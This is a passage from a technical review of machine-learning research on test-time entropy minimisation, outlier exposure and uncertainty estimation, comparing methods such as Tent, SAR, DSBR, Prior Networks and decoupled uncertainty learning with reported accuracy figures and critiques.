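Tent also fails under three common conditions that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) identified in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*: a mixture of corruptions, very small batches, and label frequencies that change over time. All three interfere with batch normalisation. One mean and variance cannot represent several corruptions, and a very small batch has too few images to estimate them well. When label frequencies change, a batch may contain only dogs, and subtracting its mean then removes features that dogs have in common, which the classifier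 needs.

Group and layer normalisation avoid this by computing their statistics separately for each image. Niu and colleagues compared networks with all three types of normalisation on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They ran their own method, SAR, on the group and layer versions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Normalisation and method | Mixed corruptions | One image per batch | Images in class order |
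|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, no adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Batch, Tent | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Group, no adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Group, Tent | 13.4 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| Group, SAR | 38.3 | 34.5 | 37.2 |
| Layer, no adaptation | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Layer, Tent | 16.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Layer, SAR | 57.1 | 56.3 | 58.0 |

Tent was less fragile with a different kind of normalisation, but it could still fail. With group normalisation and severe noise, the network gradually came to predict the same class for every image. The gradients grew suddenly as this collapse began, then shrank almost to zero. With moderate noise, the gradients stayed stable and the network did not collapse. Niu and colleagues concluded that a few images with very large gradients were disrupting the adaptation.

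SAR responds in three ways. It ignores images whose entropy exceeds 2.76, which is 40% of the maximum for 1,000 classes, because many of the large gradients come from such images. For the rest, it minimises the highest entropy that any small change to the parameters could produce, which favours settings where one bad update does little damage. Finally, although SAR trains the model to lower entropy, it treats an extremely low running average of the entropy as a sign of failure and restores the original parameters.

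In the test of SAR's components, with layer normalisation and images in class order, plain entropy minimisation reached 47.6% accuracy. Ignoring uncertain images raised this to 53.1%, adding the protection against bad updates raised it to 54.5%, and adding the resets raised it to 58.2%. The resets acted only on the snow and frost corruptions, where accuracy rose from about 20% to almost 50%. SAR's averages also include some losses. With group normalisation and images in class order, SAR reduced accuracy on snowy images from 40.4% to 23.9%.

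Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Adapt in the Wild* by looking for two warning signs inside the network. To measure the first, "inequity", they averaged the features of a batch, passed this average to the classifier, and calculated how far the entropy of the prediction fell below its maximum. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction gives an inequity of 0 and a 90–10 prediction gives 0.37. The second sign is redundancy, the extent to which different features carry the same information.

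Severe corruption raised both measures before any adaptation. Inequity growth then accelerated in the early steps, and redundancy rose sharply when the network collapsed. The extended method, SAR², penalises both. It uses a running average of the features for each predicted class, so it also works with single images. Niu and colleagues report a 21.9% gain in accuracy over SAR in continuous adaptation with changing label frequencies. Across their experiments, SAR needed its emergency reset three times, while SAR² never did.

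### Why accuracy rises at all

Tent's original rationale was that confident predictions tend to be correct, so the network can learn from them. To test this, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, split ImageNet photographs with moderate noise into an adaptation set and a held-out set. They then removed from the adaptation set every image that the original network had classified correctly. These images accounted for 45% of the data and many of the network's most confident predictions.

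Tent still raised accuracy on the held-out images by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 when it adapted to all the images. The gain was still 7.88 points after every image whose true class was among the network's ten most probable was removed. Correct predictions on individual images therefore cannot be the main source of the improvement.

Press and colleagues found a better explanation in the network's features. They ran Tent for 50,000 steps on many corrupted datasets and measured how tightly the features of the test images clustered, and how far the cluster centres lay from the average features of each class in clean images. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. The distance from the clean-image averages hardly changed at first but grew as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.79 between the change in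 distance and the change in accuracy.

Corruption scatters the features of cat images, for example, and entropy minimisation clusters them again. If they cluster in the region that the classifier labels as cat, images it had misclassified can end up with the right label. As minimisation continues, the clusters remain tight but drift away from the classes they should match. This evidence is correlational, since Press and colleagues did not hold the clusters in place to test whether accuracy would last. They used the finding to estimate accuracy without labels, and did not propose a way to prevent the drift.

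### Clusters that merge before adaptation

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure starts before adaptation, because a shift can push part of one class's cluster across the decision boundary into another's. The network then predicts some classes too often, which they call prediction bias, and entropy minimisation makes the bias worse.

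Their main example is a classifier of breast tissue, trained on images from one hospital and adapted to another. About half the images at each hospital show tumours. At one hospital, the network called 62.8% of the images normal before entropy minimisation and 52.4% after, close to the true proportion. At another, the share rose from 85.0% to 100%, so the adapted network missed every tumour. Similarly, on ImageNet photographs with heavy fog, the network labelled 25.5% of the images as geysers before adaptation and 99.3% after, although only 0.2% were geysers.

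A shift parameter that adds the same amount to every score can make the bias grow. Suppose 85 of 100 images have a score of 1 in favour of normal tissue and the other 15 have a score of −1. Raising a score of 1 slightly lowers its entropy at a rate of 0.197, while raising a score of −1 increases its entropy at the same rate. The total entropy therefore falls at a rate of 70 × 0.197, or 13.8, as the parameter rises. Training raises all the scores, so images close to the boundary cross over to "normal" and the split is even more uneven at the start of the next step.

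Nielen and colleagues' correction, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), gives every predicted class the same total weight in the loss. For K classes, it multiplies the entropy of an image by

$$\frac{1}{K\,\hat{P}(\hat{y})}$$

where P̂(ŷ) is the recent share of images that the network has assigned to the same class. In the example, each "normal" prediction gets a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" prediction a weight of 3.33. The two groups then push the shared parameter equally hard in opposite directions.

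Nielen and colleagues ran their evaluation on four sets of medical images. For the three two-dimensional sets, they held out a fifth of the images from each target hospital or dataset and tested the network on them after adaptation, because average accuracy during adaptation can stay high even if accuracy collapses late. The table shows the accuracy of their convolutional networks in per cent, averaged over the classes.

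| Dataset | No adaptation | Tent | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, five hospitals | 87.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 |
| Tumours of four organs | 86.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Mammograms | 59.4 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Brain tumour type, MRI | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.0 |

Tent's average accuracy on the breast tissue images combines very different results across hospital pairs. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, for a substantial fraction of the pairs, whereas DSBR did not collapse for any of them. On the brain scans, DSBR brought little benefit, and with another type of network it did slightly worse than no adaptation.

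DSBR suits the breast tissue data because the two classes are equally common. In a screening programme where 5% of the images show tumours, DSBR would give each "tumour" prediction 19 times the weight of a "normal" one, even if the network predicted the classes in the right proportions and had no bias to correct. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can perform poorly when label frequencies change. With ImageNet-C images in class order and a transformer network, it reached 56.2% at best, while a rival method called ROID reached 86.4%. But with one image per batch, ROID scored 0.1% and DSBR scored 58.2%.

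### Where the explanations agree

In all these accounts, entropy minimisation strengthens distinctions that the network already makes, without checking whether they match the true classes. It helps if the network still groups shifted inputs by true class, only less distinctly, but does harm if the shift has caused the network to group different classes together. The result therefore depends heavily on the severity of the shift and the network's bias before adaptation. The features Niu and colleagues measured in 2025 support Nielen and colleagues on this point, since inequity was already high before adaptation to severely corrupted images.

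The two papers differ more on which images cause the damage. SAR discards uncertain images as unreliable, while *The Entropy Enigma* found that images the network gets wrong can still help. This may be partly because the results come from corruptions of different severity. The experiment that removed correctly classified images used Gaussian noise of severity 3. A network with group normalisation did not collapse in Niu and colleagues' test with the same noise and severity either, although it did on a mixture of corruptions of severity 3. SAR's filter helped at severity 5, where groups of misclassified images are more likely to have merged with the wrong class.

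An initial bias does not by itself determine whether adaptation helps. The network that called 62.8% of the tissue images normal was clearly biased, yet adaptation nearly removed the bias. Results for the same method also vary between papers. On mixed corruptions with group normalisation, Tent's accuracy was 13.4% in Niu and colleagues' experiments and 32.1% in Nielen and colleagues', although the unadapted networks were about equally accurate. No one has yet given a threshold for predicting whether a particular network will improve or collapse.

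### The same objective for language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Calculating the entropy of these probabilities requires no correct answer, so developers can minimise it using prompts alone. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of this in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, but says their paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, does little to explain why the method works.

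*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning and reports higher scores on five mathematics and science tests, for models of several families and sizes. The largest gains came from the mathematical versions of the Qwen2.5 models, which started at or near zero because they often failed to follow instructions. A model can solve a problem and still score zero if it does not give the answer in the required form, so learning to follow instructions could account for much of the increase. The gains for models that already followed instructions were smaller but still substantial, and they are better evidence of improved reasoning.

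Even those gains may reflect sharpening, where the model gives its most probable answer more often without gaining the ability to solve new problems. Sharpening alone cannot improve an image classifier's accuracy, which depends only on the most probable class. But language models usually sample tokens from their predicted probabilities, so sharpening changes how often they are right.

Suppose a model answers 60 problems correctly 60% of the time and another 40 problems correctly 30% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer to a problem otherwise. With one attempt per problem, it scores 48% on average. If training drives the entropy to zero and the model keeps only its most common answer to each problem, the score rises to 60%, but the model now always fails the 40 harder problems. Before training, ten attempts per problem would have produced at least one correct answer for about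 99% of the problems. After training, the model solves only 60% of them, however many attempts it makes.

In this example, training stalls at the accuracy of a majority vote among the original model's answers. Once the entropy is zero, the gradient vanishes, so training can't correct the remaining wrong answers. But a real model shares parameters between problems, so training on one could improve its answers to another, as Tent improved predictions on held-out images after adapting only to images the model had misclassified.

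Separating sharpening from learning therefore requires testing the model on problems it did not train on, sorted by whether the original model's most common answer was correct. Sharpening raises the score on problems where that answer was correct and lowers it on the others. A higher score on the others would indicate learning, unless it came from better formatting. Comparing the model with a copy trained only to present its answers in the required form can rule this out.

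Correct answers to problems that the original model never solved would be even stronger evidence, but only if the original model had enough attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If its chance is 0.1% per attempt, it will probably fail all 256, so a later success could come from an ability it already had.

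## Does trained uncertainty on outliers cost accuracy under shift?

Lowering entropy on shifted inputs can make a network confident in the wrong classes, and raising it on outliers risks making the network too uncertain elsewhere. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give near-uniform probabilities to images of unknown classes. Because the same parameters determine its other predictions, the classifier may also become uncertain about noisy or blurred images of known classes. A self-driving car's vision system should be uncertain about an animal absent from its training data but still recognise a pedestrian in snow.

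In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that many leading outlier detectors reduce accuracy under shift, a problem they call the "sensitive-robust dilemma". They support the claim with a theorem and experiments, and propose a training method to avoid the problem.

### A lower bound on the error

The theorem concerns a classifier f with K classes, shifted images of those classes, and outliers from other classes. It gives a lower bound on the classifier's average cross-entropy on the shifted images:

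$$\text{Error}_{\text{shift}}(f)\;\ge\;C-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\sqrt{L_{\text{out}}(f)-\log K}\,\Big]-2d$$

L_out is the outlier exposure loss at one outlier. It equals log K for a uniform prediction, so the square root measures how far the prediction is from uniform. As training makes predictions on outliers more uniform, the square root shrinks and the lower bound rises.

The distance d is the largest amount by which the average difference between two classifiers' predictions on shifted images can exceed their average difference on outliers. It is taken over all pairs of classifiers that the network could represent, and it lies between 0 and 1. If d is small, a classifier that is uncertain about outliers must also be uncertain about shifted images.

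The main text leaves the constant C unspecified, but the proof gives a formula. If every image has one certain label, C is at most 1 − 2/K. C equals this maximum if the network can give uniform predictions everywhere, for example by setting its last-layer weights to zero. With ten classes, C is then 0.8.

Suppose d is zero and there are ten classes. If the classifier assigns its top class a probability of 0.5 on every outlier and spreads the rest evenly, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, because cross-entropy is never negative. The bound is 0.32 if the top class gets 0.3, and 0.8 if the prediction is uniform.

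### How far the theorem reaches

Even the highest of these bounds does not imply any loss of accuracy. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 on every shifted image, and 0.06 to each of the other nine, has a cross-entropy of 0.8 and makes no mistakes. Making predictions more uniform lowers accuracy only if it also changes which class is most probable, and the theorem does not show that it does.

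The bound is also uninformative for two-class problems, where C is at most zero. With more classes, it depends on d, which is probably large for a flexible network. Suppose 10% of the outliers look exactly like noisy images of known classes, and the network can distinguish the other 90% from those noisy images. It can then represent two classifiers that agree on the distinguishable outliers but confidently assign different classes to every noisy image. This makes d at least about 0.9, and subtracting 2d puts the bound far below zero. With ten classes, the bound could exceed zero only if more than 60% of the outliers were indistinguishable from noisy images.

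Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption that the distance d is small by saying that outliers are very diverse and some closely resemble known classes. They illustrate this with photographs but do not measure d. Since d depends on averages over all the images, a few close resemblances are not enough to make it small. The theorem therefore describes how outlier training could do harm, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

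### Noisy images in CIFAR and ImageNet

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues took a network trained on the known classes and trained it further with outlier exposure. For the two CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from either TIN-597 or ImageNet-RC, a low-resolution copy of ImageNet. For ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the outliers came from the other 800. The shifted images were the ordinary test images with Gaussian noise added.

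The table shows results, in per cent, before and after outlier exposure. "Missed outliers" is the share of test outliers that the detector accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

| Known classes and training outliers | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | Missed outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | 96.11 → 96.04 | 87.35 → 72.57 | 41.96 → 6.63 |
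| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | 96.11 → 95.94 | 87.35 → 80.51 | 41.96 → 11.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 80.99 → 80.21 | 55.95 → 45.48 | 74.63 → 22.29 |
| CIFAR-100, TIN-597 | 80.99 → 80.15 | 55.95 → 46.25 | 74.63 → 26.88 |
| ImageNet-200, other ImageNet classes | 85.15 → 84.92 | 74.84 → 74.75 | 58.23 → 53.62 |

On the CIFAR datasets, outlier exposure greatly improved detection but reduced accuracy on noisy images by 7 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point, so a developer who tested only on those would not notice the larger drop.

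On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure barely reduced accuracy, but it also did little to improve outlier detection. When the detector used the original network's largest raw score instead of its largest probability, it missed 51.62% of outliers, fewer than with outlier exposure, and needed no further training. The small accuracy loss is therefore weak evidence that the loss disappears on larger problems, because the penalty may have had little effect.

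Another option on small images is to change only how the detector uses a trained network. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares several methods that adjust a network's internal activations after training. On average, these methods left accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images about the same.

The choice of outliers may explain part of the damage on CIFAR-10. ImageNet-RC contains all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and some of them, such as dog breeds, cats, ships and lorries, overlap with CIFAR-10 classes. Outlier exposure on this set therefore trains the network to be uncertain about some images it should recognise. The ImageNet-200 experiment avoided this problem by using separate classes, although it also differed in network and image size.

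### Which corruptions do the damage

With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, outlier exposure raised the average error rate across 15 types of corruption on CIFAR-10 from 23.64% to 32.42%. Gaussian noise was one of the corruptions it affected most. The error on images blurred as if seen through frosted glass rose from 42.35% to 81.99%. The error on motion-blurred images barely changed, rising from 19.33% to 20.00%, and the error on images with altered contrast fell from 18.19% to 16.99%.

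With TIN-597 as the outliers, the error under glass blur rose only to 51.96%, but the error under JPEG compression rose from 18.61% to 41.25%, compared with 21.37% when ImageNet-RC supplied the outliers. The network may learn to treat visual flaws common in an outlier set as signs of an unknown class. If so, the spread of uncertainty depends on incidental properties of the outlier images, which a developer could look for in advance.

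On corrupted ImageNet-200 images, the average error fell from 57.9% to 57.1%. But the comparison network had not received the additional training, which could explain a difference this small.

### A weaker penalty

Zhang and colleagues also varied the penalty strength λ on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC. They did this for outlier exposure and for an energy penalty, which acts on the raw scores f_k through

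$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

The energy penalty trains E to be high on outliers and low on known classes. The table gives the error rate on noisy images and the share of missed outliers, both in per cent.

| Outlier exposure, λ | Error | Missed | Energy penalty, λ | Error | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55 | 35.15 | 0 | 9.55 | 20.57 |
| 0.0005 | 13.58 | 8.36 | 0.0001 | 9.46 | 14.69 |
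| 0.005 | 15.48 | 6.37 | 0.001 | 10.32 | 13.54 |
| 0.05 | 17.97 | 5.71 | 0.01 | 16.43 | 8.15 |
| 0.5 | 18.53 | 5.60 | 0.1 | 24.38 | 6.11 |

These figures can be compared with each other but not with the main results, because the original network's error on noisy images is 9.55% here and 12.65% there. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The weakest setting of outlier exposure produced about 90% of the improvement in detection with 45% of the added error. The weakest energy penalty improved detection without any added error. Choosing a smaller λ can therefore avoid much of the added error. A developer can look for a suitable value by testing on labelled validation images with added noise, although this would not show the effect under other kinds of shift.

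Zhang and colleagues argue that training with the energy penalty flattens predictions, because gradient descent lowers each score in proportion to its class probability. For a 90–10 prediction, it lowers the larger score nine times as fast. On shifted images, the average entropy of the CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.11 to 1.05 after energy training with ImageNet-RC. The penalty itself doesn't require flatter predictions, since subtracting 5 from every score raises the energy by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

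With TIN-597 as the outliers, the entropy rose only to 0.14, yet accuracy on noisy images fell from 87.35% to 83.67%. Flatter predictions therefore probably do not explain all of the lost accuracy. The extra training may also have changed the features the network uses to distinguish the known classes.

### Natural shifts and the purpose of a detector

Li and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in a separate experiment. They trained one small network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using TIN-597 and λ = 0.5. They tested both networks on corrupted images, on CINIC-10 (another collection of photographs with the same ten classes), and on the nine STL-10 classes shared with CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these shifted datasets, averaged over three runs.

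Training with outliers also significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images in Li and colleagues' experiments, but not in Zhang and colleagues'. One difference is that Li and colleagues used outliers throughout training, whereas Zhang and colleagues added them for 20 passes through the data at the end. Adding outliers late may damage the features less, but neither experiment isolates the effect of timing.

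The penalty improved detection of most kinds of outlier, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as training outliers. Li and colleagues conclude that developers must choose between generalising to shifted inputs and detecting them. For images from another hospital, for instance, a correct diagnosis is usually more useful than a warning that the images look unfamiliar.

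Others object that a model shouldn't generalise to every shifted input. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and argues that a detector should reject images whose artefacts make predictions unreliable. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise tests detectors on covariate shift because a network's results can be unreliable under such shift.

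This objection justifies some extra uncertainty on noisy images but not the loss of accuracy. If noise raises a network's error rate from 4% to 13%, its confidence should fall. But outlier exposure also caused more mistakes. Ideally, training would leave the classification of a noisy image unchanged and provide a separate signal that the image is unfamiliar.

### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed a classifier called a Prior Network, which returns a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities instead of the single list an ordinary classifier returns. This distribution plays the same role as the spread of predictions in an ensemble, but it comes from a single network without sampling (*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, 2019).

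The distribution is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α_c for each class. Their sum α₀ is the precision. The final prediction for class c is

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}$$

so multiplying every α_c by the same number leaves the prediction unchanged but alters the precision. A high precision means that nearly all plausible lists of probabilities are close to the average one.

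Malinin and Gales distinguish data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlapping classes, from distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between the training and test data. The usual Bayesian account treats distributional uncertainty as part of epistemic uncertainty. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) separates the two using the same method as for an ensemble. The average entropy of the plausible lists of class probabilities measures data uncertainty, and the rest of the total entropy measures distributional uncertainty. The table shows this for two classes.

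| α for each class | Prediction | Total entropy | Data uncertainty | Distributional uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50–50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| 1 and 1 | 50–50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90 and 10 | 90–10 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| 9 and 1 | 90–10 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Values of 50 and 50 represent high confidence that the classes are equally likely, as with a blurred image that could show either a cat or a dog. With values of 1 and 1, every list of probabilities is equally plausible, which suits an image of something unknown.

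Ordinary training does not determine the precision of the Dirichlet distribution, because the usual loss depends only on the final prediction. Malinin and Gales therefore add outliers to the training data. They train the network to output a sharp distribution centred on the correct class for images of known classes, and a flat distribution, with every α_c equal to 1, for outliers. They report that Prior Networks were better than earlier methods at detecting both outliers and misclassified images on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

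Zhang and colleagues point out that the flat target has a disadvantage because its average is the uniform prediction. A Prior Network therefore learns to raise both its distributional uncertainty and the entropy of its final predictions on outliers, which gives it the same potential problem as outlier exposure.

### Decoupled uncertainty learning

Zhang and colleagues' method, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), lowers the precision on outliers while trying to keep the final prediction fixed. It starts from a classifier already trained on the known classes and, in its usual form, minimises

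$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\lambda\max\big(0,\;h_0+m-h\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\Vert\,p_0\big)\Big]$$

Here h₀ and h are the distributional uncertainty at an outlier before and after the additional training, and m is the desired increase. The last term penalises differences between the new prediction p and the original prediction p₀, with strength γ. DUL therefore combines two of the policies for unseen inputs, raising distributional uncertainty while keeping the output close to the pretrained model's.

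Zhang and colleagues use differential entropy for h. It is larger when the Dirichlet distribution is more spread out, and it can be negative. If training changes the α values at an outlier from 90 and 10 to 9 and 1, h rises from −2.12 to −1.31. The predicted probabilities stay at 90% and 10%, so the KL term remains zero.

The table shows accuracy on noisy images and missed outliers in per cent, from the main experiments.

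| Known classes and training outliers | Prior Network: accuracy | Prior Network: missed | DUL: accuracy | DUL: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | 85.52 | 4.28 | 88.01 | 5.89 |
| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | 79.23 | 17.27 | 87.93 | 6.87 |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 50.14 | 18.36 | 56.27 | 12.49 |
| CIFAR-100, TIN-597 | 47.67 | 24.99 | 56.19 | 23.32 |
| ImageNet-200, other ImageNet classes | 74.40 | 63.84 | 75.59 | 49.14 |

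In all five settings, DUL was at least as accurate on noisy images as the original network and missed fewer outliers than outlier exposure. On the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10, its average error with ImageNet-RC was 23.71%, almost the same as the original network's 23.64%. Training on outliers therefore does not have to reduce accuracy under these corruptions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested outlier exposure and the energy penalty with the term that keeps predictions fixed, again for CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC. With outlier exposure, accuracy on noisy images recovered to 87.41%, but missed outliers rose from 6.63% to 29.56%. The two terms conflict because outlier exposure requires uniform predictions on outliers, while the added term preserves the original predictions. With the energy penalty, accuracy recovered from 79.03% to 87.45%, and missed outliers rose only from 3.61% to 6.17%. The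 detector therefore needs a score that can change while the class probabilities stay the same. Energy is also such a score, so the Dirichlet distribution is not essential.

### The costs of keeping the prediction fixed

DUL preserves confident mistakes by design. If the original network assigns 99% probability to "dog" for an unfamiliar animal, the training term encourages keeping that prediction. Only the precision indicates that the input is unfamiliar, so DUL doesn't protect a system that uses the class probabilities alone.

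Keeping the total entropy fixed also changes the meaning of data uncertainty. Since the total is the sum of the two parts, raising distributional uncertainty forces data uncertainty down. In the two-class example, data uncertainty falls from 0.32 to 0.28 without any new information about whether the image is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues observed such a fall on photographs of textures and regarded it as expected. DUL's data uncertainty on outliers is therefore not a reliable measure of their ambiguity.

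The separation is also incomplete in the ImageNet version, which restricts every α_c to at least 1 and uses the precision α₀ itself to measure distributional uncertainty. With 200 classes, a 90% prediction leaves 10% of α₀ for the other 199 classes, whose values add up to at least 199, so the precision cannot be below 1,990. A 50% prediction allows a precision as low as 398. DUL can therefore raise distributional uncertainty least on the outliers that the network misclassifies most confidently, which may limit its detection on ImageNet-200, where it still missed about half of the outliers.

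### Would the detector accept the noisy images?

The accuracy figures count every noisy image, including any that the detector would reject. DUL's distributional uncertainty rises with noise, even though its training penalty applies only to outliers. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, its average differential entropy rose from −21.23 without noise to −14.58 at the highest noise level, against a maximum of −12.80 for ten classes. A system that rejects inputs with high distributional uncertainty might therefore reject many noisy images that it would have classified correctly.

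*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a suitable test called full-spectrum detection, in which the detector must accept both ordinary and shifted images of known classes and reject only images of unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues measured classification of noisy images and detection of outliers separately, so their results do not show how well DUL would do on both at once.

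In the reported experiments, DUL also gave predictions with much lower entropy on noisy images. At the highest noise level, its average entropy was 1.14, compared with 2.28 for a network trained on the same outliers without DUL's regularisation. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30, so the comparison network was almost completely uncertain. This is strong evidence that training a network to be uncertain on outliers can also make it uncertain on known classes, but it does not show that DUL's more confident predictions are calibrated.

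The tests of DUL used added noise and other artificial corruptions, so its effect on natural shifts, such as those in Li and colleagues' experiment, is unknown. The largest test had 200 classes and used a ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication with a larger network or on all of ImageNet.

Recent work on outlier exposure still relies on small images. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines outlier exposure with a method for averaging a network's weights, and reports 69.94% to 73.94% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, depending on the version. These figures do not show whether accuracy falls under shift. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, accuracy fell by less than one point on ordinary images but by about ten points on noisy ones.

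## Can a trained variance be checked without labels?

Many of the penalties described so far directly change the variance that users later read as a measure of reliability. A low variance at an unlabelled input may mean that the data support a confident prediction, but either a low or a high value may only reflect a penalty that pushed the variance in that direction. Labels would settle the matter, but people use these methods because they lack labels at those inputs. Any check without labels must rely on some other link between variance and error, and training on the variance can break that link.

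### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) derived an identity that relates the spread of an ensemble to its error. Suppose M members predict μₘ at some input, their average is μ∗, and the true value is y. The squared error of one member is

$$(\mu_m-y)^2=(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2+2(\mu_m-\mu_*)(\mu_*-y)+(\mu_*-y)^2$$

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because their deviations from μ∗ sum to zero. This leaves

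$$(\mu_*-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. The table applies this to two members when the true value is 10.

| Predictions | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
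| 6 and 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 0 and 12 | 52 | 36 | 16 |
| 8 and 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

Forcing both members to predict 6 removes the spread and leaves the ensemble error at 16. Moving their predictions to 0 and 12 multiplies the original spread by nine and also leaves the error unchanged. Without the label, we can measure the spread but not the error, and a spread of zero can occur with an error of any size.

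Spread can still be informative if it has not been trained. Suppose each member's prediction is the true value plus an independent error with mean zero and variance v. For two members, the expected spread and the expected squared error of their average are both v/2. A spread of 4 would then suggest a squared error of about 4 for the ensemble. The actual squared error of 16 is larger because both members are too low, and the spread does not include error that all members share.

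Penalising the spread makes it an unreliable measure of error, even when the members share no error. If training moves both predictions to their average, the expected squared error of that average remains v/2, but the spread falls to zero. The pseudo-labels in UCVME pull predictions at unlabelled inputs together in this way, so agreement there is weak evidence of accuracy.

### The bias that variance leaves out

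Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that shared errors make current estimates of epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete. They start from the bias–variance decomposition. For squared error, with f(x) for the true average label and f̂(x) for the model's prediction, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]\big)^2+\mathbb{V}\big[\hat f(x)\big]$$

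The averages cover label noise, possible training datasets and random choices during training, such as the initial weights. The three terms are noise, squared bias and variance. Bias arises when the model cannot represent the true function, or when limited data and regularisation keep training from finding it. Better knowledge could reduce bias, so Jiménez and colleagues count it as epistemic uncertainty, although the usual variance estimates omit it.

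They demonstrate this with a function that oscillates rapidly with little noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. To measure how much predictions really vary, they trained reference networks on 20 separate datasets, with ten random starts each. The table gives averages for models trained on 100 examples. The last column gives the square of the average bias, which has the same units as the variance. The average squared bias is at least this large.

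| Method | Predictive variance | Average bias | Average bias, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.007 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.022 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.036 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.038 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.018 |

For the ensemble, dropout and the Gaussian process, the squared bias is at least three times the variance. On the left of the range, the ensemble's members missed the oscillations but made largely similar predictions. Their variance outputs included the missed oscillations as noise, because the loss for a variance output is smallest when the output equals the noise plus the squared error of the mean. At labelled inputs, the total uncertainty can therefore be about right even though its two parts are wrong. This correction isn't available at unlabelled inputs, where the squared error can't be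 computed.

An ensemble also misses part of the variance, because all its members train on the same data. Jiménez and colleagues measured this on records of New York taxi journeys by dividing the training data into 100 separate subsets and training five networks on each. The predictions of these 500 networks had an average variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random starts. A deep ensemble's estimate of the variance was 0.0083.

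They add that regularisation lowers variance while raising bias, so the remaining variance measures only part of the error. They are referring to weight decay, dropout and early stopping, but the argument is stronger for a penalty that targets the variance directly. Regularisation tends to raise bias but does not always do so. In the linear example, shrinking the second coefficient added no bias when its true value was zero.

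Posterior variance accounts for bias on average if inference is exact and the true function is drawn from the prior. The expected squared error of the posterior mean then equals the posterior variance, including the part that comes from shrinking estimates towards the prior. A penalty on unseen inputs often amounts to a new prior. In that case, the equality depends on whether the new prior is right, which cannot be determined from the variance.

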